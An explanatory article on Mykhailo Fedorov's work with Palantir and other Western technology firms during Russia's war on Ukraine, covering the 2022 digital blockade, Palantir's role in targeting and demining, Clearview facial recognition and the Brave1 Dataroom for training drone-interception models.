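# Mykhailo Fedorov's Partnerships with Palantir and Other Western Technology Firms

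## How Fedorov recruited Western technology firms after the 2022 invasion

Mykhailo Fedorov brought Western technology companies into the war against Russia, first as Ukraine's digital minister and later as its defence minister. Within a day of Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, he was writing publicly to the heads of American technology firms. In June, he and the president received Alex Karp of Palantir, the first chief executive of a major Western company to visit wartime Kyiv. Palantir is an American company whose software combines data from many sources so that analysts and commanders can search it and act on it. Other firms supplied cloud storage, cyber defence, satellite internet and facial recognition.

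Fedorov became an outside adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky on digital matters in May 2019. Later that year he entered parliament and then joined the government as deputy prime minister and minister of digital transformation. His portfolio expanded in 2023 to include innovation, education, science and technology, and he became first deputy prime minister on 17 July 2025, according to a list of his posts that the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media published when he moved to the defence ministry in January 2026. Zelensky announced his removal from the ministry on 15 July 2026, according to *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor, 2026).

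### The digital blockade

Before the invasion, Fedorov and Zelensky wanted to make Ukraine the most convenient country in the world for online public services, Fedorov recalled in TechCrunch's *Ukraine’s Mykhailo Fedorov talks about corporate sanctions and running a government* (2022). Once the war began, he turned to getting technology firms out of Russia. On 25 February he posted a letter on Twitter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asking Apple to stop supplying Russia and to block the App Store there. "Modern technology is perhaps the best answer to the tanks", he wrote (Euronews, 2022). Two days later he tweeted at Mark Zuckerberg of Meta that Russia was ruining real life in Ukraine while Zuckerberg built the metaverse. Fedorov mostly posted in Ukrainian but switched to English for this campaign. In a BBC interview reprinted by MyJoyOnline, he called Twitter a "smart and peaceful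 tool to destroy Russian economy".

Fedorov called the campaign a "digital blockade", or sometimes an embargo. He told Jacob (2022), of the Indian newspaper Malayala Manorama, that every Russian citizen, and not only the government, should feel the harm of the war so that Russians would protest. The Internet Protection Society, a Russian internet-freedom group, answered that sanctions which cut Russians off from information would only strengthen Vladimir Putin's regime. Fedorov was unmoved, and considered Russians who stayed silent complicit.

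Apple paused its sales in Russia and cut off Apple Pay. Google, by Fedorov's account to Jacob, stopped its advertising, payment and cloud services and blocked the state channels RT and Sputnik on YouTube. It is hard to say how much of this was Fedorov's doing, because President Biden had announced sanctions on the day of the invasion that restricted Russia's access to electronics, computers and semiconductors, and companies worried about their brands had their own reasons to leave. In mid-March, Fedorov was still calling on Apple and Google to close their Russian app stores.

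Fedorov's appeals to technology firms were less spontaneous than they looked. When he tweeted at Elon Musk to ask for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, a truckload of terminals arrived within about two days. But he told TIME that month that his ministry "had done a lot of homework" and that talks with Musk were already far along before the tweet.

### Palantir's reputation before Kyiv

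Palantir approached Ukraine without Fedorov having to shame it on Twitter. The company was looking for a war in which to prove itself, and people disagreed sharply about its record.

Karp, Peter Thiel and others founded Palantir, and the CIA's venture-capital arm supplied some of its early money. The company sells software platforms rather than data. A customer, such as a police agency or a bank, connects its own scattered records to the platform, and its staff can search them together, draw links between people, places and events, and manage cases. Palantir went public in 2020. Fortune (2026) reported revenue of $1.407 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, up 70% from a year earlier, with 77% of it from the United States.

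Palantir had a reputation in American defence circles for aggressively pursuing contracts. It sued the US Army in 2016 over the Army's plan to develop an intelligence-analysis system in-house, won, and became a supplier of the tactical version after a new competition (C4ISRNET, 2022). It also worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI to flag objects in surveillance footage. Karp did little to soften this image. A few weeks before the trip to Kyiv, Fortune (2022) quoted his earlier remark that "bad times are good for Palantir".

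Human-rights groups objected instead to Palantir's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Amnesty International's *Failing to Do Right* (2020) describes two operations. In 2017 ICE used Palantir's case-management software in an operation aimed at the parents and carers of children who had crossed the border alone, and arrested more than 400 people. In August 2019 it used another Palantir product, FALCON, to plan workplace raids in Mississippi that led to nearly 700 arrests and separated children from their parents. Amnesty concluded that there was a "high risk" that Palantir was contributing to human-rights violations, and that the company had failed to examine that risk properly. Amnesty International UK's *USA* cited the same record in objecting to Palantir's part in the National Health Service's Covid-19 data store.

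Palantir (2020) replied that it had contracts only with ICE's criminal-investigations division. It wrote that it had turned down work with the division that detains and deports people because it was concerned about the treatment of migrants. The investigations division made 44,069 arrests in 2018, of which 1,525, or about 3.5%, were civil arrests of undocumented workers at workplaces. The reply answers only part of Amnesty's charge, because both operations Amnesty described involved the investigations division and the 2018 figures predate the Mississippi raids. Palantir conceded that the division's closeness to immigration enforcement raised "legitimate and important questions" about complicity.

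### Karp in Kyiv, 1 and 2 June 2022

*How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024), a TIME cover story that includes interviews with both Karp and Fedorov, gives the fullest account of the visit. Early on 1 June 2022, Karp and five colleagues walked across the border from Poland. Armed guards drove them in two Toyota Land Cruisers down empty highways, past bombed buildings and burned-out trucks, to reach Kyiv before curfew. The next day an escort took Karp into the bunker of the presidential palace.

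Karp told Zelensky that he was ready to open an office in Kyiv and to put Palantir's data and AI software to work for Ukraine's defence. He thought that working together could let David beat a modern Goliath. His hosts were less sure what to make of him, though Fedorov, who was in the room, told Bergengruen that they at least knew the company's reputation. Fedorov also said that Ukraine was at first interested in such offers out of desperation, because Russia was threatening to topple the government and Kyiv needed whatever help it could get.

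According to the office of the President of Ukraine (2022), the parties discussed cooperation in defence, security and digitisation. Zelensky called the visit a sign that Ukraine was open for business despite the war and welcomed Palantir's readiness to invest. Karp offered an office and joint development with Ukrainian specialists. Fedorov spoke about countering Russian cyber threats and said his ministry's priorities were the blockade of Russia and attracting top international companies to Ukraine. He said cooperation with Palantir would help "strengthen our army and defeat the enemy as soon as possible".

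That last sentence was a non-binding forecast made on the day of the meeting, and the parties described the outcome differently. The president's office wrote that Karp was "ready" to open an office. Fedorov went further in a tweet that day, quoted in The Hill's *Palantir CEO travels to Ukraine for Zelensky meeting*, saying they had "agreed on office opening and digital support of Army". Palantir's tweet mentioned only a discussion of the war and the role of software in Western security. The official summary also does not mention AI; that detail comes from Bergengruen's article, published twenty months later.

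Palantir followed through by hiring Ukrainian engineers to adapt its software and deal with the bureaucracy. By the autumn of 2023 it had a local team of fewer than a dozen people, who worked with officials from shared offices in Kyiv. By then, more than half a dozen government agencies were using its products for work ranging from military targeting to mine clearance and keeping schools open. When Karp returned in May 2026, the President of Ukraine's *President Met with CEO of Palantir* (2026) again described his 2022 trip as the first by the head of a major Western technology company. Fedorov was a little more careful, calling Karp "one of the first" in remarks that appear in Ukrinform's *Zelensky, Fedorov meet CEO of American company Palantir to discuss defense cooperation*.

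### From asking for help to selling a proving ground

In the spring of 2022, Ukraine had no real procedure for handling technology companies' offers of help. Officials took what was offered, from cloud services to experimental drones and jamming kits, and Fedorov's deputy Alex Bornyakov described the period to Bergengruen as chaos. By summer the ministry had decided to ask for investment instead of donations, with Israel's start-up sector as the model, so that the same companies might help win the war and then support the economy after it.

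Fedorov and Bornyakov first tried the new pitch in July 2022, a month after Karp's visit, at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Lugano, Switzerland. They extended special tax breaks to defence-technology companies and took "trade missions" to London, San Francisco, Toronto, Brussels, Davos and Dubai. Offers came in faster than the ministry could sort them. In 2023 it opened Brave1, a government platform where companies and ordinary Ukrainians can propose military technology. By early 2024 Brave1 had received more than 1,145 submissions, and hundreds were in battlefield tests, according to Fedorov's office.

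Fedorov could offer companies access to the front. They could reach ministers directly, put a product in front of soldiers who needed it, learn quickly whether it worked and change it. Drone makers, for example, could test their aircraft against real Russian jamming, which no peacetime test range provides. Around the time of Bergengruen's reporting in late 2023, Fedorov told her that Ukraine "is the best test ground for all the newest tech" because companies could try it there in real conditions. In June 2022 he had spoken more plainly of attracting international companies. Karp made much the same point as Fedorov when he said that Palantir could do things on the battlefield that it could not do in a domestic setting.

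The pitch succeeded in attracting companies. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and other foreign investors put more than $10 million into D3, an accelerator for Ukrainian military start-ups. Deborah Fairlamb, whose fund invests in such firms and who therefore has an interest in promoting them, said that buyers at a European defence conference would not look at a product without a "Tested in Ukraine" stamp. As demand grew, the ministry could be selective. A senior Palantir executive left one meeting in Kyiv with the impression that officials now thought companies were lucky to be there.

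High attendance at a trade show does not show how much the technology was helping the army. In November 2023, with Ukraine's counteroffensive stalled, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, Bill LaPlante, told a defence conference that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much" and predicted that Silicon Valley would try to take the credit anyway.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Clearview AI

Most of the early help was more conventional than Palantir's. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied cyber defence and cloud services, and helped move critical government data to the cloud, where a missile strike on a building in Kyiv could not destroy the only copy. Bergengruen puts the combined commitment of these three companies and Starlink at hundreds of millions of dollars, but she does not break the sum down by company or separate free services from those that Ukraine or its allies paid for.

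Fedorov said the most about Google. In March 2022 he credited it with imposing restrictions in Russia, changing Google Maps, and providing air-raid alerts, information for refugees and Project Shield, which protects websites against attack. He was thus pressuring Google and receiving services from it within the same few weeks. His relationship with Microsoft became routine, and by late 2023 he was holding regular calls with its leaders.

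Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition software that looks for matches to a photograph of a face in a very large collection of pictures gathered from the internet. Ukraine began using it within weeks of the invasion to identify dead Russian soldiers. Fedorov told WIRED in April 2022 that one of two goals was to notify the soldiers' relatives. By early 2024, some 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using the software, which Leonid Tymchenko, a deputy interior minister, called the country's "secret weapon". Ukrainian officials said it had helped them identify more than 230,000 Russians who took part in the invasion. They had also used it to find Ukrainian collaborators.

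Privacy advocates and human-rights groups warned that unchecked access to the tool from Clearview, which already faced accusations of breaking privacy law in Europe, could lead to mass surveillance. The same search that identifies an enemy soldier can be used on any Ukrainian at a checkpoint, and it will still work after the war. Facial recognition also returns likely matches, not certain ones, and errors are more likely when the photograph shows a dead man's damaged face. A wrong match could send news of a death to the wrong family or mark a civilian as a collaborator. The figure of 230,000 comes with no error rate, so it is not possible to say how often, if ever, this has happened.

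Ukrainian officials defend the technology as necessary, saying that identification lets them link individual soldiers to evidence of war crimes. Fedorov presented the messages to families as a way of telling Russians about the war's toll on them. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, has said that people only really appreciate the technology in a crisis. These are reasons for using the tool, but they do little to resolve concerns about false matches and what will happen to the system in peacetime.

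### Gifts, contracts and unpublished terms

The type of each arrangement matters because a supplier can withdraw a gift, a buyer can enforce a paid contract, and a memorandum of understanding usually records intentions without obliging anyone to pay or deliver.

Bergengruen reported in February 2024 that Ukraine had not paid for Palantir's tools and services, though the company's earnings data suggested that partner countries had contributed tens of millions of dollars towards the cost. The public record of the June 2022 meeting does not mention a signed contract or memorandum. Sources differ on whether Ukraine paid for Clearview's software. WIRED, citing Reuters, wrote that Ukraine had "purchased" it, while Bergengruen lists it among the help that officials accepted in the first months.

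Companies that gave Ukraine free products could still benefit. Palantir wanted to show what its software could do and to shed its image as a secretive contractor for spies, and it says its targeting models improve with each strike. Clearview's Ton-That said Ukrainian engineers had made his product "a lot better". So the companies received experience and data from Ukraine, if not money. Neither they nor the Ukrainian government appears to have published the terms of these early arrangements, which determine how much of that the companies may keep and what they may sell to other customers.

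## Palantir's software in targeting and demining

The Ukrainian armed forces use Palantir's software in targeting, the process of finding, identifying, choosing and striking a target and then checking the result. Palantir does not comment on operations, so most public information about this use comes from demonstrations the company gave to journalists and from remarks by Karp, Fedorov and Ukrainian officers. Ukraine's Ministry of Economy uses Palantir's software to decide which mined land to deal with first, and both parties published the outline of their agreement for that work.

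### From a satellite image to a strike

In October 2023 a Ukrainian engineer at Palantir showed Bergengruen how the software handles battlefield data. It takes in drone footage, satellite images, reports from people on the ground, radar that can penetrate cloud, and thermal images that can reveal troop movements and artillery fire. She wrote that analysing that much material would, until recently, have taken hundreds of people.

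Some of the imagery comes through MetaConstellation, a Palantir tool that uses commercial satellites and other data to give a near real-time picture of an area. The user asks what is happening at a certain place and time, and the tool schedules a suitable combination of satellites to observe it. An essayist for TIME, who saw the tool in Palantir's London office in 2023, wrote that it can also run recognition algorithms at the source, so that the user downloads only the images in which they detect something.

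Palantir's platform then combines the imagery with classified data from Ukraine and its allies. An intercepted radio call may reveal that a unit is a headquarters without giving its exact location, so it has to be matched with satellite images of vehicles whose purpose is unclear. Analysts would have far too many pictures and recordings to match by hand, but the software can do it almost at once. A Palantir engineer told the TIME essayist that this was "not a relevant domain for a human to exist in".

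The software shows the officer enemy positions and a set of options for striking them. How it ranks those options is not public. The TIME essayist guessed that a command post has hundreds or thousands of telltale signs, which the algorithms grade by relevance. Once there is a target, the platform compares the weapons that have the range and power to hit it and suggests the best one available. The user has to confirm the suggestion. After the strike, the system uses an estimate of the damage to improve later suggestions.

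On this account, the software proposes options and a person makes the decision. Fedorov described it similarly at a Palantir event in Davos in January 2023. Dastin (2023) reported for Reuters that, according to Fedorov, Ukraine gathered information on enemy movements in a system such as Palantir's, and its military then decided what to do.

The TIME essayist put the time from detection to strike at two or three minutes, compared with perhaps six hours under older methods. These figures are uncertain because the essayist gave no source for them and was watching a demonstration in London, where nobody had to find a gun within range or wait for ammunition.

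### How Palantir's software relates to DELTA

Ukraine's own battlefield-management system, DELTA, does many of the same things. It shows units a shared map of the fighting. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka began building it in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas, and the defence ministry took it over in 2023, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Soldiers open it on a phone, tablet or computer, and their level of command determines how much they can see.

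By late 2024, military personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to the map each month. Each entry has a classification, an image and a source, so another user can contact the person who reported it. DELTA's developers had also added Avengers, an AI tool that searches video from drones and fixed cameras for enemy equipment. The defence ministry said in September 2024 that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 items a week. Another module, Target Hub, distributes targets among neighbouring units, according to The Insider's *General AI*, an August 2026 overview. As the last step before firing, many artillery crews use Kropyva, a separate Ukrainian program, to calculate the direction and distance to a target.

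In August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, Fedorov's predecessor as defence minister, announced that DELTA would become "the only source for all data exchange" across the armed forces, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*. None of these accounts explains how Palantir's platform and DELTA exchange data, or whether they do so directly. The known uses suggest that DELTA serves mainly as the common map for units at the front, while Palantir's software mainly does heavier analysis of satellite images and intelligence. Both are also used to find targets.

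Ukraine also has a political reason to keep DELTA. In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) see it as partly reflecting Ukraine's wish to keep sovereign control over the system that links its sensors, units and commanders.

### Karp's claim about "most of the targeting"

On 1 February 2023, at an event Palantir hosted in Palo Alto, Karp said the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". A Palantir spokesperson told Dastin that the software helped Ukraine target tanks and artillery, for instance, but Dastin's report gives no figures.

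It is not clear what Karp meant by "most". Palantir's software might have been the first to detect most of the targets, or officers might have picked most targets from its list of options. It might only have processed some of the data behind most strikes, which would be a much weaker claim. An outsider would need records showing which system supplied each target to test any of these readings, and Ukraine has good reason to keep such records secret during a war.

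Others have confirmed that Ukraine uses the software for targeting, but not how much of the targeting relies on it. Wright (2023), in *The leading light in Kyiv’s fight against war crimes*, wrote that the Ukrainian military had been using it against Russian tanks and artillery for months. He added that unnamed defence experts thought it had been instrumental in holding off much larger forces. Bergengruen repeated the claim about "most of the targeting" a year later but attributed it to Karp. Bienvenue and colleagues noted in December 2025 that independent verification was still limited.

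Karp has since become more careful. In a May 2026 interview with UNITED24 Media, which Litnarovych (2026) reported in *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive*, he said that Palantir had a "very large role in a lot of the targeting acquisition" and added, "Part of that system is us, but a large part was built by them." He went further in remarks to the German newspaper Die Welt, carried by Harici, saying that when Ukrainians conduct air defence or targeting operations, "almost all the code is written by them and controlled by ...", and that Palantir has no access to the data.

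This does not show that the claim was false in 2023. DELTA has grown a great deal since then, so Palantir's share may have shrunk. Karp was also promoting Palantir at its own event in Palo Alto, whereas in the Die Welt interview he was urging Europeans to buy proven Ukrainian technology. The public evidence supports the more modest claim that Palantir's software has played a real part in Ukrainian targeting since at least early 2023, alongside systems that Ukrainians built. Nobody outside the two organisations can put a percentage on its contribution.

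### Fedorov's list of May 2026

Fedorov described the joint work with Palantir in a Telegram post after he and Zelensky met Karp in Kyiv on 12 May 2026. According to Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv*, he said it included a system for detailed analysis of air attacks, AI for processing large volumes of intelligence, and the use of Palantir's technology in planning deep strikes (attacks on targets far behind the front, including inside Russia). He also mentioned the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers train AI models on combat data.

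The Ukrainian site Censor.NET quoted the same post with less definite verbs in *Ukraine and Palantir Technologies are implementing AI in war, Fedorov says*. The air-attack system "is being created", the intelligence tools "are being implemented" and the deep-strike technology is "being integrated". So Fedorov was describing at least some work in progress, though his post listed it under the results of the cooperation.

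His own ministry was more restrained about Palantir. In *AI and Ukraine’s defence strategy*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine wrote that officials showed Karp Ukrainian AI tools already used to analyse combat data, detect Russian targets and plan missions. It added that Ukraine and Palantir "may jointly develop" further technology. The office of the President of Ukraine mentioned combat operations and civilian needs but did not describe any particular system.

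Outside evidence is strongest for the software's use in deep strikes. On 31 May CNN reported from inside a unit that plans long-range drone attacks for HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. Khomenko summarised the report for the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media in *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia*. The operators were using a program called PRISMA, which Khomenko describes as Palantir's. It collects data from earlier drone flights, including their routes, where Russian forces shot drones down, and which areas Russian radar covered. It uses this data to look for gaps in the air defences and calculate new routes for the next wave, sometimes while a mission is under way. Monitoring centres in several places run the system, so the loss of one does not stop the operation.

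CNN saw the software at work less than three weeks after Fedorov wrote that Ukraine was still integrating it. It is less certain which Palantir product this was. The Insider noticed that nobody in CNN's video says the name PRISMA, which appears only in the corner of some on-screen maps. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel has suggested that PRISMA is a layer on top of Gotham, Palantir's main platform for armies and intelligence agencies. Fedorov has never said directly that Ukraine's forces use Gotham.

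It is harder to tell how much difference the software makes. The Insider notes that since March 2026 Ukraine has regularly reported hitting strategic targets 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from the front. Ukrainian drones had reached similar distances before, including in a July 2024 attack that CSIS describes on the Olenya air base, about 1,900 kilometres away, so range alone is weak evidence of what PRISMA adds. A better measure would be the share of drones that get through with and without its routes, but the published accounts do not include one.

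It is similarly hard to credit Palantir's software with much of the improvement in air defence. The Insider reports that the interception rate for Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers, rose from 83% to 91% during Fedorov's six months as defence minister. But Ukraine was also expanding its fleet of interceptor drones, and in May Fedorov was still describing Palantir's air-attack system as under construction.

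### Who decides, and who answers for mistakes

Armies value the software's speed, but it worries critics. An officer with two or three minutes to act sees a few options that the software has already filtered, and may not have time to check the images and intercepts behind them, so confirmation could become a formality. If the target is a civilian lorry, the fault might lie with the officer who approved it, the commander who set the rules, the analyst who supplied bad data or the company whose model misidentified it. Karp raised this problem in Palo Alto, at the same event where he claimed credit for most of the targeting. Asked about generative AI, he spoke of "huge ethical issues on the battlefield" and wondered who is responsible when an algorithm produces a military decision that goes wrong.

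Bienvenue and colleagues argue that opaque corporate systems increasingly shape decisions about civilian deaths without direct state oversight. They write that the models work from patterns and probabilities, and can treat a social media post as a factual record when its author was frightened or angry. They also doubt that officers can always judge such heavily marketed products.

Their evidence on harm is weaker than their argument. They point out that "precision targeting" has not prevented devastating civilian casualties in Ukraine, but they don't separate deaths from Ukrainian strikes from deaths from Russian ones, and Palantir does not sell to Russia. They also don't describe a case in which Palantir's software led Ukrainian forces to the wrong target. Secrecy may explain that, since an outsider would have little chance of tracing a mistaken strike to a particular program.

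Defenders reply that people still make the decisions. Karp said in UNITED24 Media's *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* (2026) that battlefield AI has to leave humans able "up to the last moment to pull the plug". Palantir's software also keeps an audit trail. Karp told Wright in 2023 that customers can trace where data went, who handled it and in what circumstances. Such a record could help an investigator find out who approved a strike and what information they had, but it would be less useful for finding out why a model proposed the target. Karp conceded in the same interview that nobody could yet examine how a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached its result, though a user could still judge whether the result was sound. Image-recognition models are a different technology, but officers who see only their output face a similar problem.

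How much the human does also depends on the customer. In 2023 Palantir's strategists told the TIME essayist that they had no interest in turning their software from a tool into an autonomous agent. By May 2026 the company was describing more automation to the defence publisher Janes. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that a soldier can approve a target on a phone or tablet and the system then makes the connections from sensor to weapon. In one example, the software messages an aircraft's fire-control computer directly, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, said a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within the law. Rozouvan was not writing specifically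 about Ukraine, but her report suggests that the assurance that humans decide depends on how a particular army sets up the software, since the product allows much less human involvement.

The claim that the software improves precision is plausible. If several sources agree on where a gun is, the crew firing at it should need fewer shells and hit fewer other things. A Ukrainian commander told the TIME essayist that his side could track Russian reserves in real time and strike them quickly and very accurately. Delay also puts Ukrainian soldiers at risk, because an artillery piece that moves before anyone approves the strike will keep shelling them. But neither Karp, the commander, nor the critics give an error rate. Figures on how often officers reject the software's suggestions, and how long they spend on each one, would do more to settle the argument than anything either side has published.

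### The demining agreement

The Ministry of Economy led the work on mines. It showed a demonstration version of its Palantir system to an international donor conference in Zagreb on 11 and 12 October 2023, according to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Artificial intelligence to help demining Ukraine* (2023). On 3 March 2024 the ministry announced that it had signed a partnership agreement with Palantir in London, during a visit by a delegation led by Yuliia Svyrydenko, the economy minister and first deputy prime minister. Palantir issued its own statement the next day, and Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Signs Deal With Ukraine to Use AI to Help Clear Mines* (2024) confirms the date.

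Neither announcement mentions Fedorov. He contributed to demining at most indirectly, by helping to bring Palantir to Ukraine. In 2023, as digital minister, he also spoke publicly about working with the company to make large volumes of data usable by ministries.

The two parties describe the terms in nearly the same words, and neither gives a price. They agreed to digitise demining operations under a national strategy that runs to 2033, improve how officials coordinate the release of land and choose priority regions, and use an assistant built on Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform to support decisions.

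Ukraine estimated in 2024 that 156,000 square kilometres, about a quarter of the country, might be contaminated with mines or unexploded ordnance, putting more than six million people at risk. Much of this land is suspected because fighting took place nearby, and surveys can show that some of it is safe. Clearing the rest is slow and expensive, so the order in which officials send out survey and clearance teams greatly affects how soon people can use the land again.

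Palantir's software helps set the order of demining work by putting records from many bodies in one place. It does not detect mines. According to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Automation of demining processes and the use of AI* (2024), some of the data change slowly, such as the economic value of farmland and how close contaminated areas are to communications. Other data need regular updates, including survey results, the number and condition of machines, and which disposal teams are available where. The data come from local and regional authorities, ministries and demining organisations.

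The platform links each hazard to nearby features such as roads, hospitals and fields. Analysts can then rank areas by humanitarian factors, such as closeness to large towns and critical infrastructure, and by economic ones, such as whether a field grows crops for export. The software also suggests how to tackle a chosen area, comparing drones and unmanned vehicles with traditional methods. The ministry aims to clear land faster and more cheaply.

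Neither party has said how much weight each factor gets. The weighting is as much a political choice as a technical one, because a system that favours large farms for their exports would leave a few villagers waiting for the clearance of a path they use every day. Svyrydenko said in 2023 that the system would make it possible to scrutinise demining decisions in good time and correct them. The ministry would have to publish the criteria and the rankings for anyone outside government to do so.

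The government aims to bring 80% of the potentially contaminated land back into use within ten years, a target Palantir repeats in its statement. Based on the 2024 estimate, that is almost 125,000 square kilometres, or about 12,500 a year. In the spring of 2024, the Ministry of Economy reported that Ukraine had returned about 74,000 hectares (740 square kilometres) to use since the start of the year, roughly 6% of the yearly average needed to meet the target. The ministry expected farmers to harvest another 350,000 tonnes of wheat from those fields.

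Palantir deserves little credit for that early figure, because the agreement was only weeks old and the ministry listed it among several measures, including a new scheme to compensate farmers who paid for demining. The ministry seems to have kept using the software after the pilot. In August 2026 The Insider reported that the ministry was using Foundry, Palantir's platform for civilian customers, to choose priority areas for demining. To show whether the software speeds up the work, the ministry would need to compare the cost and time per hectare in areas the software ranked with those in areas officials chose the old way.

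## Brave1 Dataroom: battlefield data for training AI

Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom on 20 January 2026. Ukrainian companies use this secure environment, which runs on Palantir's software, to train their own AI models on images that soldiers recorded in combat. The first aim is to teach interceptor drones to find Shahed attack drones, fly at them and destroy them. Fedorov had become defence minister only the week before, so much of the preparation probably took place while he was still digital minister.

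### Who runs the Dataroom and who can use it

The project belongs to Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists the project's partners as the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the armed forces, the Scientific Research Institute of Military Intelligence and Palantir. *Palantir and Ukraine’s Brave1 have built a new AI “Dataroom”* (Lunden, 2026) reports that the military bodies both supply data and use the results.

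At launch the Dataroom held visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds, and the ministry promised to add more over time. More than 50 Ukrainian defence start-ups raised over $105 million in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine, France to Launch Joint Defense-Tech Startup Grant Program*. Start-ups had money to build products, but they cannot easily film large numbers of Russian drones in flight, which soldiers do as part of their work.

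Developers apply online and must pass what the ministry calls a "mandatory security compliance procedure". The launch announcement doesn't give its criteria. Palantir told Lunden that only people with the necessary security clearance would get access. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that foreign companies could not use the Dataroom at first, mainly because the data were so sensitive.

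### Training a model to recognise a Shahed

Image-recognition models normally learn from examples that people have labelled. The model predicts whether a picture contains a drone and where, and the training program compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer tests the model on pictures that were not used in training. The ministry says companies can train, test and validate models this way for tasks from detecting and classifying a target to intercepting it without a pilot.

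Much less is public about what happens after training. Militarnyi's *Ukraine, Together With Palantir, Launches AI Platform for Drone Interception Development* reports that Brave1 and the government will put the resulting developments into use. Neither the ministry's launch announcement nor its June update says how accurate a model must be or who approves it for a drone that soldiers will fly. A good score on stored images would not be enough, because an interceptor also has to keep the target in view, steer towards it and hit it.

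Real combat images help because artificial ones contain only the conditions their makers thought to include. A distant Shahed may be a few pixels against cloud, and at night a thermal camera records its heat instead of its colour. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that the Dataroom's images cover different weather, times of day and sensors. In *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, an AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard who uses the name Jack told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range and tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres are different problems that each need their own training and testing.

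Western developers work with satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence start-ups, thinks Ukraine's advantage over these developers is that it constantly updates its data, because even real images go out of date as the landscape and Russia's equipment change.

Having a lot of footage is not enough, though. Another National Guard developer, Walrus, said that labelling and cleaning the data was, along with training, the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work, and that it mattered far more than the quality of the model. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching images of terrain, said engineers given this "magical data" would first ask what they were supposed to do with it. The case for real images is strong in principle, and the ministry says real data "significantly improves" recognition.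 But it has not published a comparison with models trained on artificial images, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Companies, models and interceptions

On 12 May 2026 Fedorov said more than 100 companies were training over 80 air-defence models (Pruchnicka, 2026, *Zelenskiy meets Palantir CEO as Ukraine expands use of AI in war*). By 27 November there were over 130 companies and more than 1,000 models, according to *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* in the Ukrainian computing publication Компьютерное Обозрение. The number of models had grown about twelvefold, while the number of companies had grown by about a third. Perhaps the later count includes every version of a model, or models that companies tried and dropped. Both figures measure activity and don't show how many drones were shot down.

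When Fedorov met Karp in May, he said Ukraine's Ministry of Defence aimed to identify every aerial target and intercept at least 95% of them. Russia had launched about 27,000 Shahed-type drones over the winter. Stopping 95% of those would still have let about 1,350 through. The target is also getting harder to reach. In January Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia could produce more than 400 such drones a day and planned to raise that to 1,000.

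The 95% aim is separate from a figure the ministry gave in June, when it wrote that a Brave1 participant had developed technology that could automate 95% of the interception process. That figure is the share of the process that is automated, and an interceptor with this technology could still miss its target. The ministry also said that new Ukrainian interceptors were already destroying Shaheds autonomously. This is the closest its account of the Dataroom comes to reporting a battlefield result, but the ministry did not give the number of hits or misses or say that the interceptors used models trained in the Dataroom.

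The Insider reported that the Shahed interception rate rose under Fedorov, but the rise does not show how much the Dataroom contributed. Measuring that would require comparing interceptors that use models trained in the Dataroom with similar interceptors that do not, against the same kinds of attack.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in August 2026 that an AI system trained on images from another training platform, Avengers Labs, detected 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The system works inside DELTA and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry did not say how often the system raises false alarms, which matters to soldiers who have to check its detections. The 70% figure covers only detection, so it is weak evidence about Shahed interceptions.

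### Data as a bargaining card

Fedorov had plans for the data beyond Ukraine's own industry. He has called it one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries, according to Hunder (2026) in *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. He told reporters in January that "frontline data has extraordinary value", that allies wanted it, and that Ukraine would build a system where they could train their software.

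Fedorov announced the opening on 12 March, after the government passed a resolution allowing it. The platform for partners was Avengers Labs, not the Palantir-based Dataroom. The defence ministry centre that develops DELTA built Avengers Labs, and DELTA supplies most of its images. By August, Avengers Labs held 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems and infantry as well as drones.

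Partners train their models inside the platform, so the original images stay under Ukrainian control. Walrus explained that this matters because footage can reveal where a unit operates, its tactics and how it chooses targets. But a partner presumably takes the trained model away, since it would have little use for the model otherwise. The arrangement may therefore give partners much of the images' value even though the images themselves stay secret.

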